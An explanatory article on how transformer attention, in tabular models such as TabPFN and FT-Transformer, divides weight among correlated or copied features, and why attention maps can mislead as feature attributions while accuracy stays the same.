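# How correlated features compete for attention in transformers, and why explanations can fail while accuracy holds

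## Attention, features and attributions: what the terms mean

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors, called tokens, and updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others, a step called attention. Transformers are best known as the architecture of large language models, but researchers also build them for tables, where a token represents a column instead of a piece of text. The attention weights are easy to extract and sum to one, so many people read them as a measure of how much each input mattered. Correlated inputs complicate that reading because, when two columns carry the same information, a transformer can divide its attention between them in many ways and predict equally well.

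A lender might train a model to predict defaults from a table of past loans, with one row per borrower. The columns record annual income, average monthly salary deposit, loan amount, branch code and whether the borrower defaulted. The deposit column carries almost the same information as the income column. The model predicts new defaults well, but then a rejected applicant asks which mattered, her income or her deposits. The model could probably have reached the same prediction using either one without the other, so it is not obvious what kind of fact would answer her question.

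### From a table row to a weighted average

A transformer works on vectors, so it first has to turn a bare number such as 42,000 into one. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, do this in their FT-Transformer with one formula per numerical feature (a feature is one input variable, here a column):

$$T_j = b_j + x_j W_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $b_j$ and $W_j$ are vectors that the network learns for that feature. Without $b_j$, an income of zero and a loan amount of zero would produce the same token. For a categorical feature such as a branch code, the network looks up a learned vector instead. It also adds one token that belongs to no feature, and at the end it computes the prediction from that token.

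The rule by which tokens exchange information comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. From each token, a layer computes three further vectors with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value vector. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

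The raw score $s_i$ is the attention logit. The middle formula is softmax, which turns the logits into attention weights $a_i$ that are all positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the value vectors $v_i$, weighted by $a_i$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, stops the logits from growing with $d$. The same computation for all queries at once is $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})V$.

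Suppose the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), so that $\sqrt{d} = 2$, and the row has three tokens.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| Loan amount | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| Branch code | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.665 × (3, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (2.09, 0.58). Income adds its weight times its value vector. If that vector were (0.3, 0) instead, income would add a tenth as much, but its weight would still be 0.665.

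An attention map is a table of the attention weights, with one row per query and one column per key. A transformer produces many of these maps. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the updated tokens. A residual path adds the attention output to the old token instead of overwriting it, so whatever the token already held passes on to the next layer, even if no query gave it much weight.

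### How TabPFN predicts

TabPFN, short for Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network, is the best-known transformer for tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They pre-trained it on around 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, their program draws a random causal graph, feeds noise into its root nodes, and passes the results along the edges through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. It then picks some nodes as features and one as the label. Columns from the same graph often share ancestors, so correlated columns must be common in this training data. Some graphs have disconnected parts, which produce columns unrelated to the label.

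During pre-training, the network receives each table with some labels hidden and learns to fill them in. After that, its parameters stay fixed. For a real table, an analyst supplies the labelled and unlabelled rows together, and the network returns predictions in a single pass. Machine-learning researchers call this in-context learning. McCarter (2025) points out in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* that "fitting" such a model merely stores the training data.

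*A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025) describes how the model processes a table. A table with $d$ features gives each row $d + 1$ tokens, one per feature and one for the label. If a row's label is unknown, a placeholder is used, for example the average of the known labels. FT-Transformer learns separate vectors for every column, but TabPFN cannot, because it was not trained on this table. Instead, it multiplies each value by one shared vector and adds a random vector for each column. These random vectors only need to differ from column to column. Every layer then applies attention twice, first across the features within a row, so that income can combine with loan amount, and then across the rows within a column, so that one borrower's income can draw on other borrowers' incomes. Rows with unknown labels receive information only from labelled rows. After the last layer, the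 network computes its prediction from the placeholder's token.

The first of these two steps, attention across features, produces the maps people inspect to see which column mattered. Version 2 has twelve layers with six heads each (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*), so it produces 72 feature maps for every row of the table, and these can differ a lot. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*) measured how concentrated each head's attention was in the regression model of TabPFN-2.5, a later release with 18 layers and three heads per layer. Their scale runs from 0 (all the weight on a single token) to 1 (an even spread). In layer 6 one head scored 0.21, while the other two stayed above 0.6 in most of the layers examined.

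Tokens also change as they pass through the network. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN version 2 a table with the target $z = a \cdot b + c$ and trained simple linear models to recover quantities from its internal vectors. By about layer 5, the linear models could recover $a$, $b$, $c$ and the product $a \cdot b$ from the label's token alone. So a token that starts out as "income" may hold more than income halfway through the network, and an attention map from a late layer shows weights on mixtures of features.

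An attention map can be read column by column only if each token holds one feature. Version 2 packs two features into each token by default, so Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) had to switch this grouping off in *TabPFN-Wide*, which extends the model to tables with tens of thousands of columns. The architecture has also changed since. *TabPFN-3* (May 2026), a report from the model's developer, Prior Labs, explains that version 1 used one token per row, versions 2 to 2.6 alternate the two kinds of attention, and version 3 compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) keeps that design and ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables. Features still interact through attention during the compression, but each token there combines three columns. The per-feature maps discussed below come from the version 2 family.

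### Informative, correlated, redundant and random features

Nobody knows for certain which columns of a real table produced the label, so researchers simulate tables in which they do know. In a simulated loan table, for example, borrowers might default according to a formula that uses only income and loan amount. Income and loan amount are then the informative features, because the label comes from them. A branch code drawn at random is a random feature, with no relation to the label or to any other column. Salary deposits, computed as a twelfth of income plus noise, are a correlated feature because they share information with income, an informative feature.

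A redundant feature adds nothing to prediction once the other columns are known. In symbols, feature $X_j$ is redundant if

$$P(Y \mid X_j, X_{\text{others}}) = P(Y \mid X_{\text{others}})$$

where $Y$ is the label. Income in cents next to income in dollars is the plainest case. The definition has some consequences that are easy to miss. Each of the two income columns is redundant given the other, yet deleting both would lose the information, so redundancy depends on which other columns the table holds. An informative feature becomes redundant as soon as an exact copy joins it. And by the letter of the definition a random feature is redundant too, which is why the word is mostly useful for columns that would predict something on their own.

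Redundancy is also a property of the data, and a model may not treat redundant features as redundant. McCarter gave the first version of TabPFN two labelled rows with a single feature, then repeated that feature 4, 16 and 64 times. The copies added no information, but they pushed the predicted probabilities further from 0.5, with less effect as the number of copies grew.

Correlation and redundancy don't always occur together in real or simulated tables, and showing this with an example requires a measure of how well a model predicts. The usual measure for yes-or-no labels is ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two defaulters get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two borrowers who repaid get 0.6 and 0.1, the defaulter has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking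 gives 1. ROC-AUC depends only on the scores and the labels, so two models that rely on different columns can have the same ROC-AUC.

Suppose a household defaults whenever its spending exceeds its income. Income follows a standard normal distribution, and spending equals income plus a gap whose standard deviation is a tenth of income's. The two columns have a correlation of 0.995. Income alone gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5 and spending alone gives about 0.545, but spending minus income gives 1. Neither column is redundant, because default depends only on the small difference between them. Measurement error is a more realistic example. If recorded income and salary deposits are both noisy records of what a borrower really earns, their average is a better record than either.

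One column can also repeat information in another when their correlation is zero, because the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relations. Suppose $x$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Its square takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the correlation between the two is zero because the negative products of $x$ and $x^2$ cancel the positive ones. The square is only a partial copy, since it loses the sign of $x$. If the five values of $x$ are instead recoded, in the same order, as 1, 0, −1, −2 and 2, the correlation is still zero, but each column determines the other completely. An analyst who screens a table for high correlations would miss both relations.

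For the TabPFN experiment in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) built correlated features as nonlinear transformations of two informative ones. These features are strictly redundant as long as the informative ones stay in the table. Correlated features in real data often aren't strictly redundant, so applying the simulated results to them requires some care.

### Attributions, and why people take them from attention

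An attribution is a number that a method assigns to a feature to express how much it contributed to one prediction, such as an applicant's low score, or to a model's behaviour over a whole table. Hollmann and colleagues support SHAP for TabPFN. SHAP is a family of methods that divide a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. Permutation importance, another common choice, measures how much accuracy falls when one column is shuffled.

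Gupta, Sethi and Kumar say people want attributions for trust, debugging and regulatory compliance, and worry that models like TabPFN are replacing simpler ones whose reasoning was easier to follow. In biology, an attribution can be the main result. Kolberg and colleagues ranked genes by the attention they received when the model classified cancer subtypes, and nine of the top ten genes for breast cancer were directly linked to the disease in the literature. They add that strong correlation between genes makes the ranking harder to interpret, since a predictive gene is not necessarily causal.

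Attention weights look well suited to measuring feature importance. They are positive shares of a fixed total, each token has one, and they come from inside the model. They also take little compute to obtain. Gorishniy and colleagues average the weights from the prediction token over heads, layers and rows, which takes one pass through the network per row, whereas permutation importance takes one pass per feature plus one more. On a table of California house prices, the attention ranking had a rank correlation of 0.81 with permutation importance, their reference, compared with 0.84 for integrated gradients, a much slower attribution method. Kolberg and colleagues used attention partly because they considered SHAP too computationally demanding and too unstable for data with thousands of columns and few patients.

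Attention weights can be read in more than one way. Kolberg and colleagues use only the weights that the label's query gives to each feature, averaged over all layers. Hu and Ghelichi plot layers separately and count the attention a feature receives from every token in the row, including the other features. A feature can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Kolberg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions. Either method would give the lender's analyst one number for income and another for salary deposits.

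## How softmax divides attention among inputs that say the same thing

The lender's analyst has one attention weight for income and another for salary deposits. The formula for a head's output, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, determines how much those two weights can vary without changing the prediction.

### Why only the group's total matters

Suppose the tokens in a group $G$ all have the same value vector $v$. For any one query, the output then splits into two parts:

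$$\sum_i a_i v_i = \Big(\sum_{i \in G} a_i\Big)\, v \;+\; \sum_{i \notin G} a_i v_i$$

When inputs have the same value vector, the head's output depends only on the sum of their attention weights. If income and deposits are two such inputs and together receive 60% of the weight, the output is the same whether they split it 30 and 30, 59 and 1, or 1 and 59. Later layers receive the output and not the weights, so the split can't affect the prediction or any measure of its accuracy.

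Correlated columns rarely have identical value vectors. Moving an amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from token $i$ to token $j$ changes the output by $\varepsilon (v_j - v_i)$, which is small when the two vectors are close. If income has the value vector (3, 0) and deposits have (2.9, 0.1), moving a fifth of the head's weight from income to deposits changes the output by (−0.02, 0.02). But a column and its square start out as quite different tokens, and the network may need several layers to give them similar content, if it ever does. The result is therefore exact for copies and becomes more approximate as the relation between the columns gets less direct.

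Some evidence from language models suggests that heads spread weight over tokens with similar content. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept only the most attended tokens in every head and counted how many a model needed to predict nearly as well as before. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one could reduce that number substantially, though the effect varied by model. Rescaling fully corrects a head's output when the dropped tokens have the same average value vector as the kept ones. The dropped tokens were therefore probably, in part, adding weight to content that the kept tokens already had.

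The logits determine both the group's total and its division. A group's total weight is proportional to the sum of $e^{s_i}$ over its members, so $m$ tokens with the same logit $s$ collect as much weight as a single token with logit $s + \log m$. Engineers use this identity to speed up image transformers. The method in *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) fuses similar image patches into one token and adds the logarithm of the number of patches to that token's logit, which gives it the influence of that many identical copies. Inside the group, the ratio of two weights is

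$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}$$

Tokens with identical keys have identical logits, so they receive equal attention weights. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, gave language models a text consisting of one repeated word. In Llama 2 and Bloom, the attention weights became uniform except for a gradual decay with distance, caused by how these models encode position. GPT-2, which adds position information to the token embeddings, still gave the first token an outsized share. Real data produce a similar pattern. *Teacher Retains Full Tokens, Student Merges Efficiently* (2026) reports that in one head of a shopping recommender, interactions with the same product had closer attention scores, while the most recent tenth of the sequence received nearly half of the attention weight.

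Copies therefore receive equal attention unless something distinguishes them. In text, the difference is usually position. In TabPFN, it could be the random vector that the model adds to each column, which gives two identical columns slightly different tokens and therefore possibly slightly different logits.

### A worked example

Suppose a table has two informative features, A and B, and six random ones. A query gives A and B a logit of 3 and each random feature a logit of 0. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weight on A is 20.1 / (2 × 20.1 + 6), or 43.5%. B gets the same weight, and each random feature gets 2.2%. We then add eight copies of A, each with a logit of 3, and raise the logit of one copy to 3.2.

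| | Original table | Eight copies of A added | One copy raised to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.5% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| B | 43.5% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| The raised copy | – | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| A and its copies together | 43.5% | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Six random features together | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

A's own weight falls by more than three quarters, although its logit and content are unchanged. The information in A now has twice as much total weight as it had in the original table. An analyst who looked only at column A would wrongly conclude that the head relies less on that information.

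The last column of the table shows a problem for rankings. The copy's logit is 0.2 higher than A's, so it gets 22% more attention ($e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$). The group's total changes by only 0.3 percentage points, so the output hardly changes, but the copy is now the top feature. B drops with A from joint first place to joint second, even though B itself hasn't changed.

### Copying every column and copying one

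If every token appears $r$ times, the output stays exactly the same, because the numerator $\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i$ and the denominator $\sum_i e^{s_i}$ both grow by a factor of $r$. *What Softmax Throws Away* (Yu and Ha, 2026) calls this repetition invariance. In the example, nine tokens for each feature would give 72 tokens. Each A token would get 4.8% of the attention, but the nine A tokens together would still get 43.5%, so the output would not change.

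An older theorem covers whole networks. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that a transformer without position information gives the same output for any two inputs that contain each symbol in the same proportion. Such a network can determine whether a string has more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even, because doubling a string with an odd number of a's makes the number even without changing the proportions. The theorem does not strictly apply to TabPFN, whose random column vectors make copies distinguishable. Pasting in every column of a loan table nine times would also not quite preserve the proportions, because the single label token takes part in the same softmax.

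Copying A alone shifts the output towards A. Suppose A's value vector is $(x_A, 0)$, B's is $(0, x_B)$, and the random features have value vectors of zero. The output goes from $(0.435\,x_A,\ 0.435\,x_B)$ to $(0.874\,x_A,\ 0.097\,x_B)$, so A counts nine times as much as B. Suppose also that $x_A$ and $x_B$ are independent and normally distributed, the label is positive whenever $x_A + x_B$ is positive, and the model scores each row by adding the output's two entries. ROC-AUC then falls from 1 to about 0.87.

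Adding copies changes a group's total weight as well as how that weight is divided, so the freedom to divide it does not explain why accuracy would hold. Something must compensate for the change in the total, and the most direct way is through the logits. If the network lowers the logit of each of the nine A tokens by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, together they weigh what A weighed alone, and the original output returns exactly. (This is the correction from *Prune-and-Merge* with the sign reversed.) In the resulting attention map, however, B has 43.5% and column A has 4.8%, even though the head draws equally on the information in each. In this example, perfect compensation makes the map more misleading about A and B than no compensation.

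A first layer can't make that correction, because it computes A's logit from the query and A's own key, and neither contains information about the copies. By later layers the tokens have exchanged information, so their keys could reflect the presence of similar columns. An FT-Transformer trained on the table with the copies in it could also learn lower logits for those columns. TabPFN's parameters are fixed, so it would have to make any such adjustment while processing the table.

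Other parts of the network can also compensate. A different head might attend mostly to B, a later layer might amplify the weakened entry, or the residual path might already hold B's information from an earlier step. Sometimes little compensation is needed. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ have a correlation of 0.9, the same nine-to-one tilt lowers ROC-AUC only from 1 to 0.99, because $9x_A + x_B$ ranks the rows almost as $x_A + x_B$ does. Stable ROC-AUC alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

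### A fixed budget or a learned preference

Hu and Ghelichi write that correlated features "compete with informative features for attention" in TabPFN. "Compete" can mean two largely unrelated things.

One kind of competition is arithmetic. The logarithm of a weight is $\log a_i = s_i - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the last term is the same for every token. Adding a token makes that term larger and lowers all the other weights by the same factor. In *Screening Is Enough*, Nakanishi (2026) objects to softmax because how relevant a token appears depends on which other tokens are present. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) adds that the normalising term does not change the ranking of the existing tokens. This arithmetic accounts for all of A's fall from 43.5% to 9.7%, which would also happen in a network with random parameters if the logits were the same.

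The other is a learned preference, in which the trained parameters give one token a higher logit than another that carries the same information. The extra 0.2 for one copy would be an example if it came from training. A preference changes the ratios between weights, whereas the fixed budget leaves them unchanged. In the example, the ratio of A to a random feature is 20.1 both before and after the copying. One check is therefore to compare ratios instead of weights, within each row of each head. This check is clean only in the first layer, because in later layers the new columns may have changed the tokens themselves. It is also inexact for maps averaged over heads or rows, because the softmax denominators no longer cancel exactly in the ratios.

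A more direct check is to change the attention weights and see how the prediction changes. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with Pythia, a family of small open language models, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. Early in training, the models tend to rank John, the repeated name, above Mary. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model picks the right name 32% of the time. This is partly because some attention heads copy the repeated name to the output.

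Two mentions of John raise the model's score for John by less than the sum of their separate effects. The shortfall is about 1.05 logits in the 160-million-parameter model. The network may have learned to direct attention in a way that restrains the copying, or the two mentions may simply divide a fixed amount of attention. To distinguish these explanations, Dahiya and Blondin built what they call a passive split. They took each copying head's attention weights at the final position in a matched prompt and divided the total weight on the two mentions equally between them. They left the value vectors unchanged and compared the result with that from the original weights. They measured the score of the correct name minus the higher of the scores for the repeated name and an unrelated name.

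Equalising the weights changed the results by less than 0.02 in all seven combinations of model size and training stage, and in six of them it gave the better result. If learned routing protected the model, equalising should have made the results worse. By comparison, replacing the output of the copying heads improved the same measure by 0.50 in the 160-million-parameter model and by 0.14 in the one-billion-parameter model. Several of the uncertainty intervals extend past 0.02, so the result does not prove that the two treatments are equivalent. The group-total formula predicts this result for two tokens with nearly the same value vector.

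Because the method holds the total weight on the copies fixed, it can rule out a consequential preference between them but can't detect a preference for or against the group. For example, it would miss a network that had learned to put less weight on both mentions of John.

The same models also contain a clear learned preference for one mention of a name over another. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, one head puts 93% of its final-position attention on the second mention of the repeated name, whereas an equal split would put at most 50% on each mention. The head put less than 1% on that second mention at the worst checkpoint and 85% a thousand training steps later. It lowers the repeated name's score, and replacing its output with an average cuts the right name's lead by 2.66 logits.

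An analyst could apply the passive split to a table by making the weights on income and deposits equal in each head, without changing their sum, and then running the rest of the network. If the prediction did not change, the ranking of the two columns in the attention map would not affect it.

### Why random features behave differently

Adding random features also reduces the weight on A. If 504 more random features with a logit of 0 widen the example to 512 columns, the weight on A drops to 3.7%, lower than with eight copies in the table. The random features now hold 93% of the total, but each has only 0.18%, so A and B still have 20 times the weight of any random feature and rank first and second. Hu and Ghelichi observed the same ranking in TabPFN, where the two informative features kept the top two places as the table grew to 512 columns.

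A query scores A highly because of what is in A's key, and a copy of A has nearly the same key. The network therefore can't lower the copy's logit without also lowering A's, unless it can distinguish the two. It can lower a random feature's logit without this side effect because nothing ties that feature's key to A's.

The output also changes, but less harmfully, because random features shrink the attention on A and B by the same factor and $x_A$ and $x_B$ keep their one-to-one ratio. If the random features have value vectors of zero, every row's score shrinks by that factor and ROC-AUC stays at 1. If those value vectors aren't zero, their weighted average makes up most of the output. A later layer can subtract the part of that average that is constant across rows, but the rest is noise.

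The ranking is safe only as long as the random logits stay low, and in practice they vary. Mudarisov and colleagues give a formula for how many tokens one must keep, in order of weight, to retain all of the useful ones. With $K$ useful tokens out of $L$, and a probability $p_L$ that any given competitor outscores the weakest useful token, the expected number is

$$K + (L - K)\, p_L$$

Suppose the random features' logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each then has a chance of about 0.00135 of exceeding A's logit of 3. The expected number above A is 0.008 with six random features and 0.69 with 510, so adding random features makes it more likely that at least one exceeds A.

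A further test used text, with questions whose answers each depend on one supporting sentence. As unrelated background was added, up to about 4,000 tokens, the supporting sentence received less total attention and fell in the ranking. Each background token became less likely to outrank it, but the number of tokens grew faster than that probability fell. Enough random inputs can therefore displace an informative one, whereas a single copy of the informative input can displace it with only a slightly higher logit.

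### What another normalisation changes

The requirement that softmax weights sum to one also affects how to read attention maps. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the weights cannot all fall together, even when no token is worth much attention. If A and B are removed from the example, each of the six random features gets 16.7%. Language models often put this surplus weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

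Researchers have proposed several replacements for the rule that the weights sum to one. The table applies some of them to the example with the logits held fixed, although a network trained with a different rule would learn different logits.

| Rule | Weight on A, original table | Weight on A, eight copies added | Weight on each random feature, eight copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.435 | 0.097 | 0.005 |
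| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 0.426 | 0.097 | 0.005 |
| Elastic-Softmax, offset −1 | 0.310 | 0.035 | 0 |
| $L_p$ denominator, $p = 1.1$ | 0.484 | 0.121 | 0.006 |
| Sigmoid of each logit | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.500 |

Adding 1 to the denominator lets all the weights approach zero when every logit is very low, but it has almost no effect here. Elastic-Softmax, from Fu and colleagues, runs ordinary softmax, adds a learned negative offset divided by the number of tokens, and sets any negative weights to zero. With the offset at its starting value of −1, any weight below an equal share becomes zero. In their comparison of normalisation rules, Elastic-Softmax cut the average weight on the first token from 5.5% to 0.2% at almost the same loss. In another of their tests, however, a variant without Elastic-Softmax had a slightly higher average score. In the example, Elastic-Softmax sets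 the weights on the random features to zero, but A and its copies still divide the remaining attention.

A sigmoid converts each logit into a weight independently. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so adding copies of A doesn't change A's weight. Nakanishi's screening mechanism also avoids normalising across tokens, and it bounds each similarity score and sets it to zero below a learned threshold. Of 12 attention mechanisms tested on the same language model, only screening kept both prediction and retrieval reliable on texts longer than those in training without adjustment at inference.

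None of the rules in the table removes the tilt. Nine tokens with the same weight and value vector contribute nine times what B does, whether or not the weights sum to one. A sigmoid would keep A's weight at 0.953 and let the group's contribution grow ninefold. A normalisation rule that uses only the logits can't correct the tilt, because the logits don't identify which tokens are copies.

The $L_p$ denominator comes from Yu and Ha, who call the method mass-aware attention. Writing $m_i$ for $e^{s_i}$, they replace the sum in the softmax denominator with a norm:

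$$A_p = \frac{\sum_i m_i v_i}{\left(\sum_i m_i^p\right)^{1/p}}, \qquad p \geq 1$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives ordinary attention. For larger $p$ the output points in the same direction but is longer, and its length increases as the weights are spread more evenly. If the whole input appears $r$ times, the output grows by a factor of $r^{1 - 1/p}$, which is 1.22 for nine repetitions and $p = 1.1$. The length of the output therefore carries some information about how much evidence went into it. The ratios between the weights are the same as in softmax, so for given logits an attention map ranks the features in the same order.

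Whether a network should have that information depends on the data. Nine purchases of the same product are better evidence of a habit than one, but duplicating an income column adds no evidence about income, and a longer output could make the model overconfident.

Yu and Ha tested the method mainly on data like purchase records, where repetition is informative. Their main experiment covered four models that predict future links in a network of interactions, each on three datasets. ROC-AUC rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, though only from 0.860 to 0.863 on average. They also trained simple linear models to predict eight statistics, such as how often a pair had interacted, from the link-prediction models' internal vectors. The average $R^2$, the share of variance explained, rose from 0.400 to 0.418, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The clearest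 improvement was in a statistic based on the number of links each endpoint already had, which became easier to recover in all 12 combinations. The method also lowered loss by 2.6% in models that predict the type and time of the next event.

Elsewhere the method gained little or nothing. With a more flexible, nonlinear model reading the same eight statistics, average recovery hardly changed, and one statistic, the density of a node's neighbourhood, became harder to recover. On ICEWS18, a dataset of political events, ranking quality fell by 0.2%. In a question-answering task, it became much easier to tell from the internal vectors whether all the supporting passages were present (AUC 0.79 against 0.58), but the model's own judgement of this did not improve (0.609 against 0.614). In a model of events in space and time, the extra signal appeared at the attention output but vanished one step later,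 at a layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard size. Moving the normalisation before attention preserved the signal, but the rearranged model still predicted less well than the original design.

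## When attention spreads over a correlated group and when it settles on one member

A head can divide its attention among exact copies in any way without changing its output. But most correlated columns differ slightly, and these differences can make one division more accurate than another. They can also lead training to favour one member of the group even when that doesn't improve accuracy.

### Averaging noisy copies

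Suppose a lender holds nine records of each borrower's income, from payslips, tax returns, bank statements and so on. Each record equals the true income plus an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors are independent. If a head gives record $i$ a share $w_i$ of the group's attention, with the shares summing to one, the weighted average equals the true income plus an error of variance

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

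This is smallest when the shares are equal, when it equals $\sigma^2/k$ for $k$ records. The table applies the formula to nine records with $\sigma^2 = 1$. True income also has variance 1. Borrowers repay whenever their true income is above average, and the model scores them by the weighted average.

| Division of the group's attention | Error variance | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All on one record | 1 | 0.83 |
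| Half on one record, the rest shared equally | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Equal shares | 0.11 | 0.97 |

Here, spreading attention evenly gives the best predictions, so a flat attention map doesn't indicate that the network has failed to learn which column matters. Hu and Ghelichi make a similar point about TabPFN. They suggest that correlated features offer alternative ways to get the same signal, and compare this to the case in XGBoost, a decision-tree method, where two features would improve a tree almost equally.

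When some records have less error than others, uneven attention is better than equal shares. With independent errors, the best share is proportional to one over the error variance. If one record has an error variance of 1 and another has 4, the best split is 80 to 20, which gives a variance of 0.8. An equal split gives 1.25, which is worse than using the better record alone. The head produces the 80 to 20 split when the two records' logits differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

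Averaging helps less when the records share their errors, for example because several of them come from the same payroll system. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ records has error variance $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/k)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging nine records reduces the variance only to $0.56\sigma^2$, and it stays above $0.5\sigma^2$ however many records are added. At $\rho = 1$ the records are exact copies, and averaging them doesn't reduce the variance at all.

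A head may therefore spread its attention because averaging helps or because nothing distinguishes the copies. An analyst could tell which by moving all of the group's weight onto one member. In the table above, this lowers ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.83, but it would change nothing if the members were exact copies.

In Hu and Ghelichi's correlated-feature test, the correlated features are functions of the informative ones, so averaging them removes no noise. But in the causal models that Hollmann and colleagues use to generate TabPFN's pre-training tables, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. Two columns with the same cause can then be separate noisy measurements of it, and a network that averages them will often predict better. A plausible conjecture is that TabPFN learned to spread attention over similar columns for this reason and does so even where averaging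 doesn't help.

### How an early lead grows

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, can favour one copy over another. Raising the logit $s_i$ raises token $i$'s weight and lowers all the others. For a head with output $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, the net effect is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(v_i - o)$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, carry this through to the training loss $L$. If $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, then

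$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = a_i\; u \cdot (v_i - o)$$

Gradient descent raises a token's logit when more weight on that token would lower the loss, and lowers the logit when more weight would raise the loss. Two tokens with equal value vectors have the same $u \cdot (v_i - o)$, so their updates differ only through $a_i$, and the token with more attention gets the larger update.

In this way, a small lead can become a large one that nothing in the data justifies. If training adjusted the logits directly, in very small steps, the quantity $e^{-s_1} - e^{-s_2}$ would stay constant for two such tokens. If their logits start at 0.1 and 0, the first token has 11% more weight. By the time the first logit reaches 3, the second has reached only 1.93, and the first token has 2.9 times as much weight. The second logit never exceeds 2.35, however high the first one rises.

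The lead grows only while the group is gaining attention. If the group has too much attention and training reduces it, the leader loses attention faster than the other members and the gap narrows. Once changing the group's attention in either direction no longer reduces the loss, the gap stays where it is. Agarwal and colleagues argue that attention often stabilises early in training while the value vectors keep changing. If so, a lead that arose by chance in the first few steps could remain in the final attention map.

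They also describe a feedback loop between attention and content. The update to a token's value vector is a sum over queries, weighted by the attention each query gives that token. A token with more attention therefore has its content adjusted more strongly to suit the queries that use it, and so attracts more attention. Even two tokens that start with equal value vectors could diverge this way.

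Both arguments are limited because a transformer computes keys and values from the tokens with shared matrices, so it has no separate logit or value vector to adjust for each token. One copy can get more attention than the others only if something distinguishes its token, such as a column identifier.

Even then, the shared content holds the copies together. Suppose each logit is $w \cdot x_i$, where training changes only the vector $w$, and each of two copies has the token $x_i = h + e_i$, with common content $h$ and an identifier $e_i$. If the contents and identifiers of all the tokens are at right angles to each other, and the two identifiers have the same length, one update changes the copies' logits in proportion to

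$$(a_1 + a_2)\,|h|^2 + a_i\,|e_i|^2$$

The first term is the same for both copies, so only the second widens the gap. In the earlier example, the gap grew from 0.1 to 1.07. If $|e_i|^2$ is a tenth of $|h|^2$, the same average rise in the two logits widens the gap only to about 0.11. An early lead therefore grows much less when the identifiers are small relative to the content.

Whether an accidental lead in attention grows therefore depends on the architecture. FT-Transformer learns its column vectors, so training can change the income token without changing the deposits token. The token that gets more attention changes more, so its lead can grow. TabPFN uses random column vectors, which Hollmann and colleagues added to help the model distinguish columns with the same entries in a different order. These vectors might also give one copy a small lead on a particular table, but the model isn't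 then trained on that table, so training can't amplify the lead.

Different heads can also settle on different things. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences where several earlier positions carry information of varying statistical importance. The heads first converged on the dominant pattern and later specialised in distinct ones. If three heads each put all their attention on a different copy of income, the average over heads gives each copy a third, as it would if every head spread its attention evenly. Hu and Ghelichi's heatmaps average over heads and rows, so the spreading they show could include cases where attention settled on one member of the group in a given head and row.

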